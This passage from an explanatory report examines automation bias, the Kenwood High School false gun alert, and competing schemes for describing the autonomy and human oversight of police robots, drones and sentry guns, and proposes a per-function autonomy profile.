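The cadets had also done much better during practice, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for this. They think military training may explain it, which is plausible, but the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the survey said the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training". This is reasonable if the description is true. But if a police chief or a salesperson exaggerates a system's test results, a well-trained reviewer may check it less carefully.

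Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. This figure is hard to believe as a measure of distrust, because the advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject nearly all the correct advice. The figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that someone may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

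Neither experiment closely resembles a control room. The participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, while someone reviewing an alert usually sees the software's conclusion first. Reviewers may therefore be more prone to automation bias than the participants, but they also have more practice and may take more care when a mistake could put someone at gunpoint. Both experiments also left out errors of omission, so they can't show whether a guard stops looking when the software raises no alerts.

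Better software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. With 12 false alerts in a year across London, many officers will never see one, so they will have good reason to trust the next match even when it is wrong.

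### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of October 20, 2025, a student was sitting with teammates outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, holding a bag of crisps. At 7:04 the Omnilert system flagged a possible gun. By 7:06 the school system's head of safety, a safety manager and a police department facilitator had reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it.

At 7:17 the school's principal reported the same alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local police station. The first officers arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. They drew their guns and, Stevens reports, handcuffed the student.

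The principal did not at first see that the reviewers had cancelled the alert. A state inspector general investigated, and The Banner, a local news organisation, reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal got it as a text message, opened the video link and enlarged the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in this way on a phone could miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after trying to reach the safety staff and then hearing from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

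The school system had sent the alert to principals only to keep them informed. Under its procedures, the principal had no part in approving the alert and should have dealt directly with the central safety staff. But a principal who sees what may be a gun on their own school grounds is unlikely to treat the alert as background information. The software had flagged an object that might be a gun, but the report that reached the officers left out that uncertainty, and 19 minutes later they were looking for a person with a weapon.

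Accounts differ on what caused the false detection. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand and had shown no bias. The student's grandfather still believes that race played a part and asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Testing the software can't answer that question, even if the software treats everyone alike, because the question is about the principal's decision.

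The inspector general also found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had needed a call to the police. That is lower than the 8% in the invented example, so the schools depend heavily on their reviewers. School officials told investigators that administrators had been trained before the system went live, but they had no attendance records. The inspector general recommended training administrators twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with the company's app so that everyone sees the same thing.

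### Three kinds of human involvement and five kinds of failure

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a more exact way to describe what a reviewer can do. It uses the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation, which is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question (here, a person) and continue with the answer. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different results, and stopping the program doesn't count as a result.

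In "trivial monitoring", the person answers no real questions from the program, like a driver who can only accept or reject one route from a navigation program. In "endpoint action", the person answers one question at the very end, like a driver who picks from several routes. In "involved interaction", the person answers several questions along the way, like a driver who helps to plan the journey from the start.

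By this definition, a safety officer who can only validate or cancel a gun alert is a trivial monitor. A police officer takes an endpoint action when they see a face match and choose whether to ignore it, watch the person, talk to them or arrest them. A guard would be more involved if they could correct the software's description of an object and have it search other cameras again. These distinctions are useful because all three arrangements count as "in the loop".

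The word "trivial" is misleading, however, for a job that can keep armed police away from a teenager. Chiodo and colleagues use it only to describe how little the person affects the computation, and they accept that being able to stop a process can be crucial for safety. Their categories also largely leave out what happens if the person does nothing. A system that waits for approval and one that goes ahead unless somebody objects could both count as trivial monitoring, but that difference could matter more than any other to a student flagged for holding a bag of crisps.

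They prefer involved interaction because the person can see and correct more of the program's work. However, it also makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. This would be a serious drawback after a wrongful arrest, when a court may need to know who decided what.

They also sort failures into five types. The Kenwood case has something in each, although the last entry is an inference.

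| Type of failure | At Kenwood |
|---|---|
| Machine | The software took a student's hand and what it held for a sign of a gun |
| Process | The principal could report an alert to police after the reviewers had cancelled it |
| Interface | Someone enlarging the image on a phone could miss the cancellation |
| Human | The principal called for help without knowing about the cancellation |
| Outside pressure | Fear of a school shooting probably made waiting seem dangerous |

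People tend to notice the human failure first. Chiodo and colleagues describe a case in which two guns got through a sports stadium's security scanning system and the blame fell on "human error". They think better integration of the people and the software can prevent many such errors. A principal who had seen "cancelled" across the picture would probably not have called the police.

### Is confirmation still worth having?

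Confirmation can still protect people from the software's mistakes. In the invented example, even the reviewer who approves half of the false alerts spares 50 unarmed people a confrontation with police, but misses about one in every twenty armed people the software catches. The Kenwood reviewers were right, and the student would have been left alone if their decision had been final. In London, the officers who spoke to people after false matches did not arrest any of them.

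A person can also use information that the software doesn't have. A guard may know that the drama club is rehearsing with a toy gun, and an officer can ask someone their name. Better software makes fewer mistakes but doesn't replace this knowledge. The objection to confirmation is that it can be worth a great deal or nothing, and an outsider who knows only that a human approves each alert can't tell which.

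### What makes confirmation a real check

Chiodo and colleagues take four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The person must understand the system well enough, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, be able to intervene effectively, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. These conditions are sensible but abstract, and for someone who confirms alerts they become more practical questions about the job.

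The reviewer needs enough time to check each alert. Over an eight-hour day, the 109 alerts in the example would arrive about four and a half minutes apart. If the same crowd came through the gates in the 90 minutes before a football match, the alerts would average one every 50 seconds, and some would arrive together. Chiodo and colleagues describe an extreme case, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. It first warned its driver 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the driver to do anything useful.

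Reviewers also need information that didn't come from the software. False alerts come from the images that looked most like a gun or a wanted man, so a reviewer who sees only the same frame may well make the same mistake, and adding a second reviewer may not help much. A view from another camera, footage from the seconds before the alert or a call to someone on the spot would help more. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found independent verification to be among the most effective ways to reduce automation bias. An explanation from the software can backfire if it is too simple or too hard to follow. Reviewers could also record what they see before they learn what the software found, as participants in the aircraft experiments did.

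A person who confirms detections needs the authority to reject them in practice as well as under the rules. A junior guard who will lose their job over one missed gun, but will hear nothing about fifty false alarms, has a reason to confirm every detection. In Thompson's case, the officers doubted the match but still went on as if the alert had to be disproved. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, the organisation is responsible for the resulting mistakes, which aren't evidence of an individual's bias.

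Reviewers can't improve without learning about their mistakes, but some mistakes are hard to discover. The police soon find out if a reviewer approves a false alert, but if a reviewer cancels a true one, the armed person may walk away and nobody will know. One remedy is to mix in test alerts with known answers, as airports do when they project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. This would also keep reviewers attentive when real mistakes are rare, and it would let the police estimate the two approval rates in the table, which they need in order to judge how well their human check works. The tests would have to stay inside the review room, because a test alert that reached armed officers could repeat what happened at Kenwood.

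Finally, everyone who might act on an alert has to know if a reviewer cancels it. Suppose the careful reviewer in the example cancels 90 false alerts, but one in ten still reaches the police through someone else who saw it. Nine more unarmed people then face armed officers, and the share of police responses that are justified falls from 46% to about 31%, even though the reviewer made the same decisions. The simplest protection is to show the alert to nobody else until a reviewer has approved it. If a school wants its principal to know sooner, a cancellation should replace the picture on the principal's phone, and the police dispatcher should ask whether the reviewers have approved the alert before sending anyone.

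## What can replace a single level?

The US armed forces and several airlines had problems when they tried to organise their machines by level of autonomy. Those problems help explain why later schemes describe separate tasks, add further scales or limit autonomy according to what could go wrong.

### Where people dropped levels

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the military's work on drones and robots. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, has a section headed "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". Some groups had turned Sheridan's levels into development plans with milestones for new vehicles. The armed services, and even groups within one service, had also spent time and money on competing definitions. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* notes that published sets of levels rarely agree.

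The task force thought the planners had misread Sheridan, whose levels described how a person and a computer were sharing work at a given moment. The planners assumed that a vehicle runs at one level throughout and that each level is harder to build than the one below. On a mission, many functions run at once, and how much of each a person handles can change from minute to minute.

According to the task force, designers who aimed for a level of autonomy neglected the screens that show operators whether the software is doing what they want, and extra staff had to make up for this. Crews of 170 people supporting one combat air patrol were not uncommon. This figure doesn't prove that aiming for levels created the need for extra staff, because commanders had also raised the number of patrols they wanted from 20 to 85.

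The Defense Science Board proposed asking instead who in the chain of command the software helps, in which phase of the mission, and what trade-offs the design makes between goals. For a police drone, software might help the pilot avoid a crane, help a supervisor choose which drone to send, or help a chief decide where to put the docks. The software might handle most of the launch and landing but little of the flight in between. One trade-off is between following a plan efficiently and noticing that it no longer fits. For example, a drone might keep following a man after the caller has said he is the wrong one.

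These are good questions for engineers, but the answers don't give a council a short description of what it is buying. The task force also went too far in saying that people supervise all systems to some degree. If a sentry gun fires before a guard can react, the guard's supervision does very little to protect the person it hits.

Airlines had similar trouble in the cockpit, and several dropped their ranked lists of automation levels. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which reported this to the FAA in 2013, also found that policies at other airlines ranged from letting pilots use whatever automation they thought appropriate to requiring the highest level possible in the circumstances.

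A ranking can also lead people to respond to a problem in the wrong way. The working group warned that switching everything off, the obvious step down to the bottom level, may be too simple a response when pilots don't understand what the automation is doing. On some aircraft, it might be better to turn off the autopilot and leave the automatic throttle on. Similarly, if a police drone starts following the wrong man, an operator who switches to fully manual control may lose obstacle avoidance while busy searching for the right one.

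The airlines that dropped their rankings let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. This probably works better for airline pilots, who train for years and fly in pairs, than it would for a lone security guard, who may need firmer rules.

### Rating tasks instead of machines

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) is based on the principle that designers automate particular tasks, not the aircraft itself. It puts each automated task into one of four categories and covers both drones and airliners.

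| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

A drone's flight to a call might be labelled "supervised" and its return to the dock "alternative". The last column is useful because it shows whether a person could do the task if the software failed, which the ten levels don't record. A police force that bought a drone with no manual controls would know from the word "autonomous" that no pilot could take over.

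The category names would be misleading for weapons. A sentry gun that can fire without supervision, but that a guard can also fire by hand, would count as "alternative", which sounds harmless. The FAA wrote the categories to help set requirements for equipment and pilots, and they don't cover whether a task should be automated.

### Adding the mission and the surroundings

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored a more ambitious scheme. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) point out in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* that a washing machine runs a whole cycle without help, yet nobody considers it highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore rates the complexity of the mission and the environment as well as independence from humans.

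Each of the three axes has several measures. The measures of human independence include how much of the mission people spend intervening, how much of the plan they make in advance and how detailed their instructions are. Those of mission complexity include the number of subtasks and how well the machine can change its plans.

One proposed measure of environmental complexity divides the number of choices open to a robot by the number that would work. Suppose a patrol robot can move in eight directions. In an empty car park, all eight would work, so the ratio is 8 ÷ 8 = 1. In a crowd where only two would work, the ratio is 8 ÷ 2 = 4, and if none would, it is infinite.

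To apply ALFUS, an evaluator breaks the mission into subtasks, scores each one on the relevant measures and combines the scores. In one example, a subtask scores 6 on a measure with a weight of 1 and 8 on a measure with a weight of 1.2, so its combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8. Combining scores this way has the same weakness as averaging Sheridan's levels, because it assumes that the steps between scores are equal.

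Huang and colleagues consider a single index for all three axes oversimplified, noting that scores of 5, 5 and 5 have the same sum as 2, 5 and 8. They suggest sometimes using the lowest score instead of the average. A robot that perceives its surroundings badly can't carry out a complex mission, however good its tactics are.

For police, the main advantage of ALFUS is that it can distinguish an empty border strip from a city street even when the human has the same role in both. But its measure of intervention time could badly misrepresent the use of force. If a guard spends two seconds of an eight-hour night ordering a robot to fire pepper gel, the intervention takes up about 0.007% of the mission. By this measure the robot is almost completely independent, even though it can't spray anyone without the guard. Other ALFUS measures would record that the robot needs approval, but averaging would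 reduce their effect on the overall score, so police would need to score the use of force separately.

### Two axes

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects that the ten levels make every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. His alternative puts human control on one axis and automation on the other, and encourages designers to aim for high control and high automation together. Police and security machines could have any of the four combinations of high or low control and high or low automation.

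| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | A bomb-disposal robot that an officer steers | A drone that flies itself but that an operator can redirect or recall at any moment |
| Low human control | A tripwire that sets off a siren | A sentry gun that fires by itself |

The scheme also separates two kinds of mistake, which the review *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-automation and over-control. The sentry gun is an example of over-automation. An example of over-control would be a drone whose pilot can accidentally switch off its collision avoidance and fly into a helicopter.

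Shneiderman is right that human control and automation can rise together, since adding a recall button to a drone doesn't make its flying less automatic. But a single point on his chart still represents a whole machine, and the Chinese AnBot would need one point for its patrols and another for its arm. The control axis also has no unit, so a guard who has to approve a hundred alerts an hour could appear to have as much control as one who approves three.

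Mann, in *The Robocop Continuum*, chose different axes for police technology after the Dallas killing. One runs from hardware to software and the other from dependence on a human operator to autonomy. This gives four types:

- **Dependent hardware**, such as the Dallas robot.
- **Autonomous hardware**, such as a robot that patrols by itself.
- **Dependent software**, such as a database that an officer searches.
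- **Autonomous software**, such as a program that flags suspects without an officer's request.

Mann's axes have the advantage of covering police software that isn't part of a robot. London's face-recognition cameras on lampposts are not robots, but they do a job that a patrol robot could also do, and the axes classify that job the same way whichever device does it. A robot that patrols by itself and checks faces belongs to two types, so this scheme also works better for classifying functions than machines.

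Mann argues that social, legal and ethical issues become more complex as one moves from dependent hardware to autonomous software. That may be true of working out who is responsible, but complexity is a poor guide to harm, since police used the Dallas robot, which is at the simple end of this range, to kill someone.

### What each side can observe, predict and direct

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues raise the more basic objection that even flexible arrangements, in which people and machines pass tasks back and forth, rely on levels of autonomy. They would start instead from interdependence, the ways each side's work depends on the other's.

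Matthew Johnson and his co-authors developed this into a method called interdependence analysis. A designer lists the steps of a job and what each step requires, then works out who could do each step and who could help. The designer then asks what each side needs to observe and predict about the other, and what it needs to be able to direct.

Suppose a drone following a man loses him under some trees. The operator has to be able to see that the software has lost him, know whether the drone will hover or go home, send it to the far side of the trees, and tell the software where the man might have gone. One drone might keep drawing a box around the spot where it last detected him, so the operator thinks it is still tracking him. Another might display "target lost" and hover. Both can follow a person automatically, so they would have the same level on most scales, but the operator of the first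 could send officers to the wrong place.

Jamieson and Skraaning found no useful guidance in research on levels for their work on nuclear control rooms. That work led them to ask a related question, whether one crew member should deal with the automation or the whole crew should see the exchange. The case of Kenwood High School, where the principal missed the cancellation, shows why police need an answer.

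Interdependence analysis comes from researchers who want machines to work less like tools and more like teammates. The FAA advises against words such as "teaming", arguing that automation is a tool and that people who think of it as a person may misjudge what it can do. This caution seems wise for police, who might otherwise treat an alert as a colleague's opinion. But the questions about observing, predicting and directing are just as useful if the robot is only a tool.

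The main drawback is that the analysis produces a list of design requirements, which differs for every job. A buyer can use the list to reject a confusing screen, but can't easily use it to compare ten products.

### Limiting autonomy where mistakes are serious

A different approach is to decide how much autonomy to allow. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended automating decisions extensively where there was little uncertainty or risk. Where there was more of either, software should do no more than suggest an option, which is level 4 on Sheridan's scale. Under this rule, a patrol robot could choose its own way around a bin, but its software could only recommend using pepper gel. The panel would consider exceptions if the design kept people alert and well practised.

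Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, have proposed "if-then" rules that set how much human control a weapon needs based on what it is for, where it operates and how it works. The levels of control are based on Sharkey's. Strict human control is the default, and states would have to agree on exceptions. A gun that defends people against incoming rockets might need only an operator with a veto, but the case for an exception would be much weaker for a gun that fires at people.

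These rules can treat the same sentry gun differently in a border strip and on a street, which neither the loop terms nor Sharkey's levels do by themselves. However, someone has to check that each rule's condition still holds. If a rule assumes that a strip has no civilians in it and a family walks in, the gun immediately needs a stricter level of control, but the software may not detect the change.

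*ARC*, the 2026 licensing proposal from the company Wybe Labs, limits a robot's autonomy according to how close its physical contact with people is. A robot that physically assists someone can go no higher than A2, and one that performs clinical or other bodily procedures no higher than A1, assisted execution. Each permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. A robot that has qualified to deliver meals by itself in a care home would have to start again in a private house.

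Robots also have to qualify for autonomy. To reach A3 (conditional autonomy) near people in an institution, a robot would need at least 400 hours of supervised work with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours (one in 400 hours), and a good record of handling problems safely.

That is a fairly weak test. Suppose a robot really needs help three times as often as the limit allows, or three times in 400 hours on average. If the interventions occur at random, the chance that it needs no more than one during the trial is

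e⁻³ × (1 + 3) ≈ 0.20.

About one in five such robots would pass. Wybe Labs says its thresholds are proposals that have not been tested empirically. The problem would be worse for police use of force, since a robot might not use force even once in 400 hours.

The contact limits also need changing before they could apply to armed machines. They depend on the most intimate contact a task requires, and a sentry gun touches no one. Read literally, they could put the gun in the "no contact" class, which has no contact-based limit on autonomy, while restricting a robot that helps someone out of a chair. ARC's fallback steps have a similar problem. When something goes wrong, the robot first secures whatever it is holding and later withdraws to a safe position, which makes sense if it is carrying a meal tray but not if it is holding someone's wrist.

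*An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017) presents a scheme designed specifically for buying security robots, with funding from the Swiss defence department's technology centre. The scheme applies one set of criteria to every robot and a second set to robots built to harm people or destroy things. Each criterion gets a green, amber or red rating, or grey if it doesn't apply. The scheme has no total score, and no number of reds rules a robot out, but the more ambers and reds a robot gets, the more strongly the buyer must justify the purchase.

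The scheme keeps a good result on one criterion from hiding a bad one on another, but it applies only to robots with some autonomy and leaves out weapons under complete human control. Christen and colleagues acknowledge that such weapons can also raise ethical and legal problems. A buyer who relied on the scheme alone would have no reason to examine a robot like the one in Dallas.

### An autonomy profile for three machines

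An autonomy profile describes how much the human and the machine each do for each function. It can also include the best questions from the other schemes, such as whether a person can take over and how many machines that person is watching. The example below covers three hypothetical machines: a patrol robot with pepper gel, an unarmed drone that responds to emergency calls, and a sentry gun in automatic mode.

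| Machine and function | Who starts it | Who can stop it | How long they have | Machines they watch | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patrol robot:** movement | Software, on a route that staff chose | Guard | 2 seconds if someone is 3 metres ahead | 6 | The robot stops |
| Detection | Software | Guard, by cancelling the alert | No limit | 6 | The robot stores its video |
| Selection | Guard | Guard | No limit | 6 | No selection is possible |
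| Force | Guard | Guard, until the gel leaves the nozzle | No limit before firing | 1, because the others stop | The gel locks |
| **Drone:** movement | Software, after an operator accepts the call | Pilot | 10 seconds after an aircraft warning | 4 | The drone returns to its dock |
| Detection | Camera operator | Camera operator | No limit | 1 | Officers lose the video |
| Selection | Camera operator, by clicking on a person | Camera operator | Any time during the pursuit | 1 | The drone stops following |
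| Force | No weapon | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| **Sentry:** movement | Software aims the gun | Guard | 20 seconds before it fires | 4 | The gun keeps aiming |
| Detection | Software | Guard, by dismissing the alert | 20 seconds | 4 | Detection continues, but the guard gets no alert |
| Selection | Software | Guard | 20 seconds | 4 | Software selects alone |
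| Force | Software | Guard, by vetoing the shot | 20 seconds | 4 | The gun fires and no one can veto it |

The sentry's last entry is the most important in the table. The guard is on the loop while the link works and out of the loop when it fails, even though nobody has changed a setting. Someone who knew only that the sentry had a human on the loop would miss this. The table also shows that the guard watches four sentries, which is too many if they all raise the alarm at once.

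The drone's pilot watches four drones, while each camera operator watches one. A single ratio of people to drones would hide that difference.

A profile applies to only one mode. If a sentry also had a manual mode, in which a guard orders each shot, its seller could publish the profile for that mode alone without saying anything false. Buyers should ask for a profile of every mode, with the operational design domain for each row.

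Some entries are easy to check. For example, an inspector can disconnect the network in an empty yard and see what the robot does. The times are harder to check because they should reflect how long an ordinary guard has near the end of a shift, which a supplier's demonstration won't show. The number of machines per person depends on the police force's staffing, so the supplier can't fill in that column alone.

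Even a complete profile doesn't give the software's error rate or show whether the guard has enough time, information and authority to make confirmation a real check. It also lists the guard as starting the pepper gel, even if the robot caused the confrontation by rolling up to a frightened man. Splitting movement into avoiding obstacles, choosing a route and approaching people, much as the Policing Project does, would help show the robot's part in this, but would add two rows for each machine.

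### What a profile costs

This table has 60 entries, while a level would need three numbers. Few council members will read the whole table for every purchase, and an important entry may be easy to overlook. The split between people and software can also change during a mission, as the Defense Science Board pointed out, so a careful profile might need separate tables for launch, pursuit and return.

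Profiles are also awkward to put into contracts. A software update could change what a robot does when it loses its link, and the supplier and the police might disagree about whether that breaks the contract. One solution is to attach the profile as an appendix and require the supplier to report any change before installing it.

A law can't include a table for every product, but it could fix only the entries that matter most. For example, it could require that a named person start every use of force and that every weapon lock when its link fails. Those two requirements would rule out the invented sentry's automatic mode while leaving the police free to decide how a drone gets back to its dock.

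Getting the facts may be the biggest difficulty. Vendors may not publish how long an operator has to veto an action, or may never have measured it. They also have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret. A thief who knows that a drone flies home when it loses its signal, for example, could use a cheap jammer to send it away. A police force could give the full profile to an independent inspector and publish a shorter one, but the public would have to trust the inspector.

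Finally, a profile describes a machine but does not predict how people will perform with it. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that replacing one ranking with separate rankings for each stage or function could leave designers with descriptions of unique situations and no general lessons. This is a fair criticism of profiles as a research tool, but it matters less to a council, which needs to know what one particular machine will do.

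### The case for keeping one number

People will summarise a profile even if its author doesn't want them to, because a headline or an agenda has room for only a few words. An official summary might at least be consistent. Numbers are also easy to search for and compare, so a police force with 40 machines could use them to decide which to examine first. ALFUS combines simple upper layers for stating requirements with detailed lower layers for testing.

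A summary becomes dangerous when people use it instead of the details to make a decision. *ARC* gives an invented example of a care robot with a weighted average score of 857. The robot doesn't get full approval because it scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the example's minimum of 750. The average provides context but doesn't affect the result.

Police could use levels in the same way, as long as each number refers to a named function. A council that reads "Level 1 for force" knows that a person decides and acts, however automated the robot's patrols are, whereas "Level 5 overall" could describe very different robots. If there is room for only one number, the level for force is usually the best choice for an armed machine. For an unarmed one, the level for selection may be a better guide to what the public should expect. A short sentence such as "it flies itself, but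 an officer chooses whom to follow" would often be better than a number.

### What police have tried

No published trial appears to have tested any of these alternatives on working police robots. The intended uses of ALFUS came closest to police work, since Huang and colleagues name bomb disposal and border security as possible applications. But they discuss each in only a few sentences, and the early work concentrated on the US Army. Much of the framework was also unfinished in 2007, including the guidelines for weighting its measures.

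The Defense Science Board drew on experience with military drones, and the FAA's categories build on decades of automation in airliners, so both have some practical basis, but mainly in flying. Mann uses axes to sort police technologies but doesn't test whether the sorting helps anyone. Christen and colleagues based their scheme on published research, 21 expert interviews and a two-day workshop. ARC's only worked case is the care home, and the if-then rules remain a proposal for weapons. The autonomy profile in the table is also untested.

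Researchers could run a basic, inexpensive trial in which some officers and council members see only a robot's autonomy level and others see its profile. Both groups would then be asked who can stop the robot, how quickly, and what happens if the network goes down. If the people with the profile took much longer and gave no better answers, the extra 57 entries would not be worth having.
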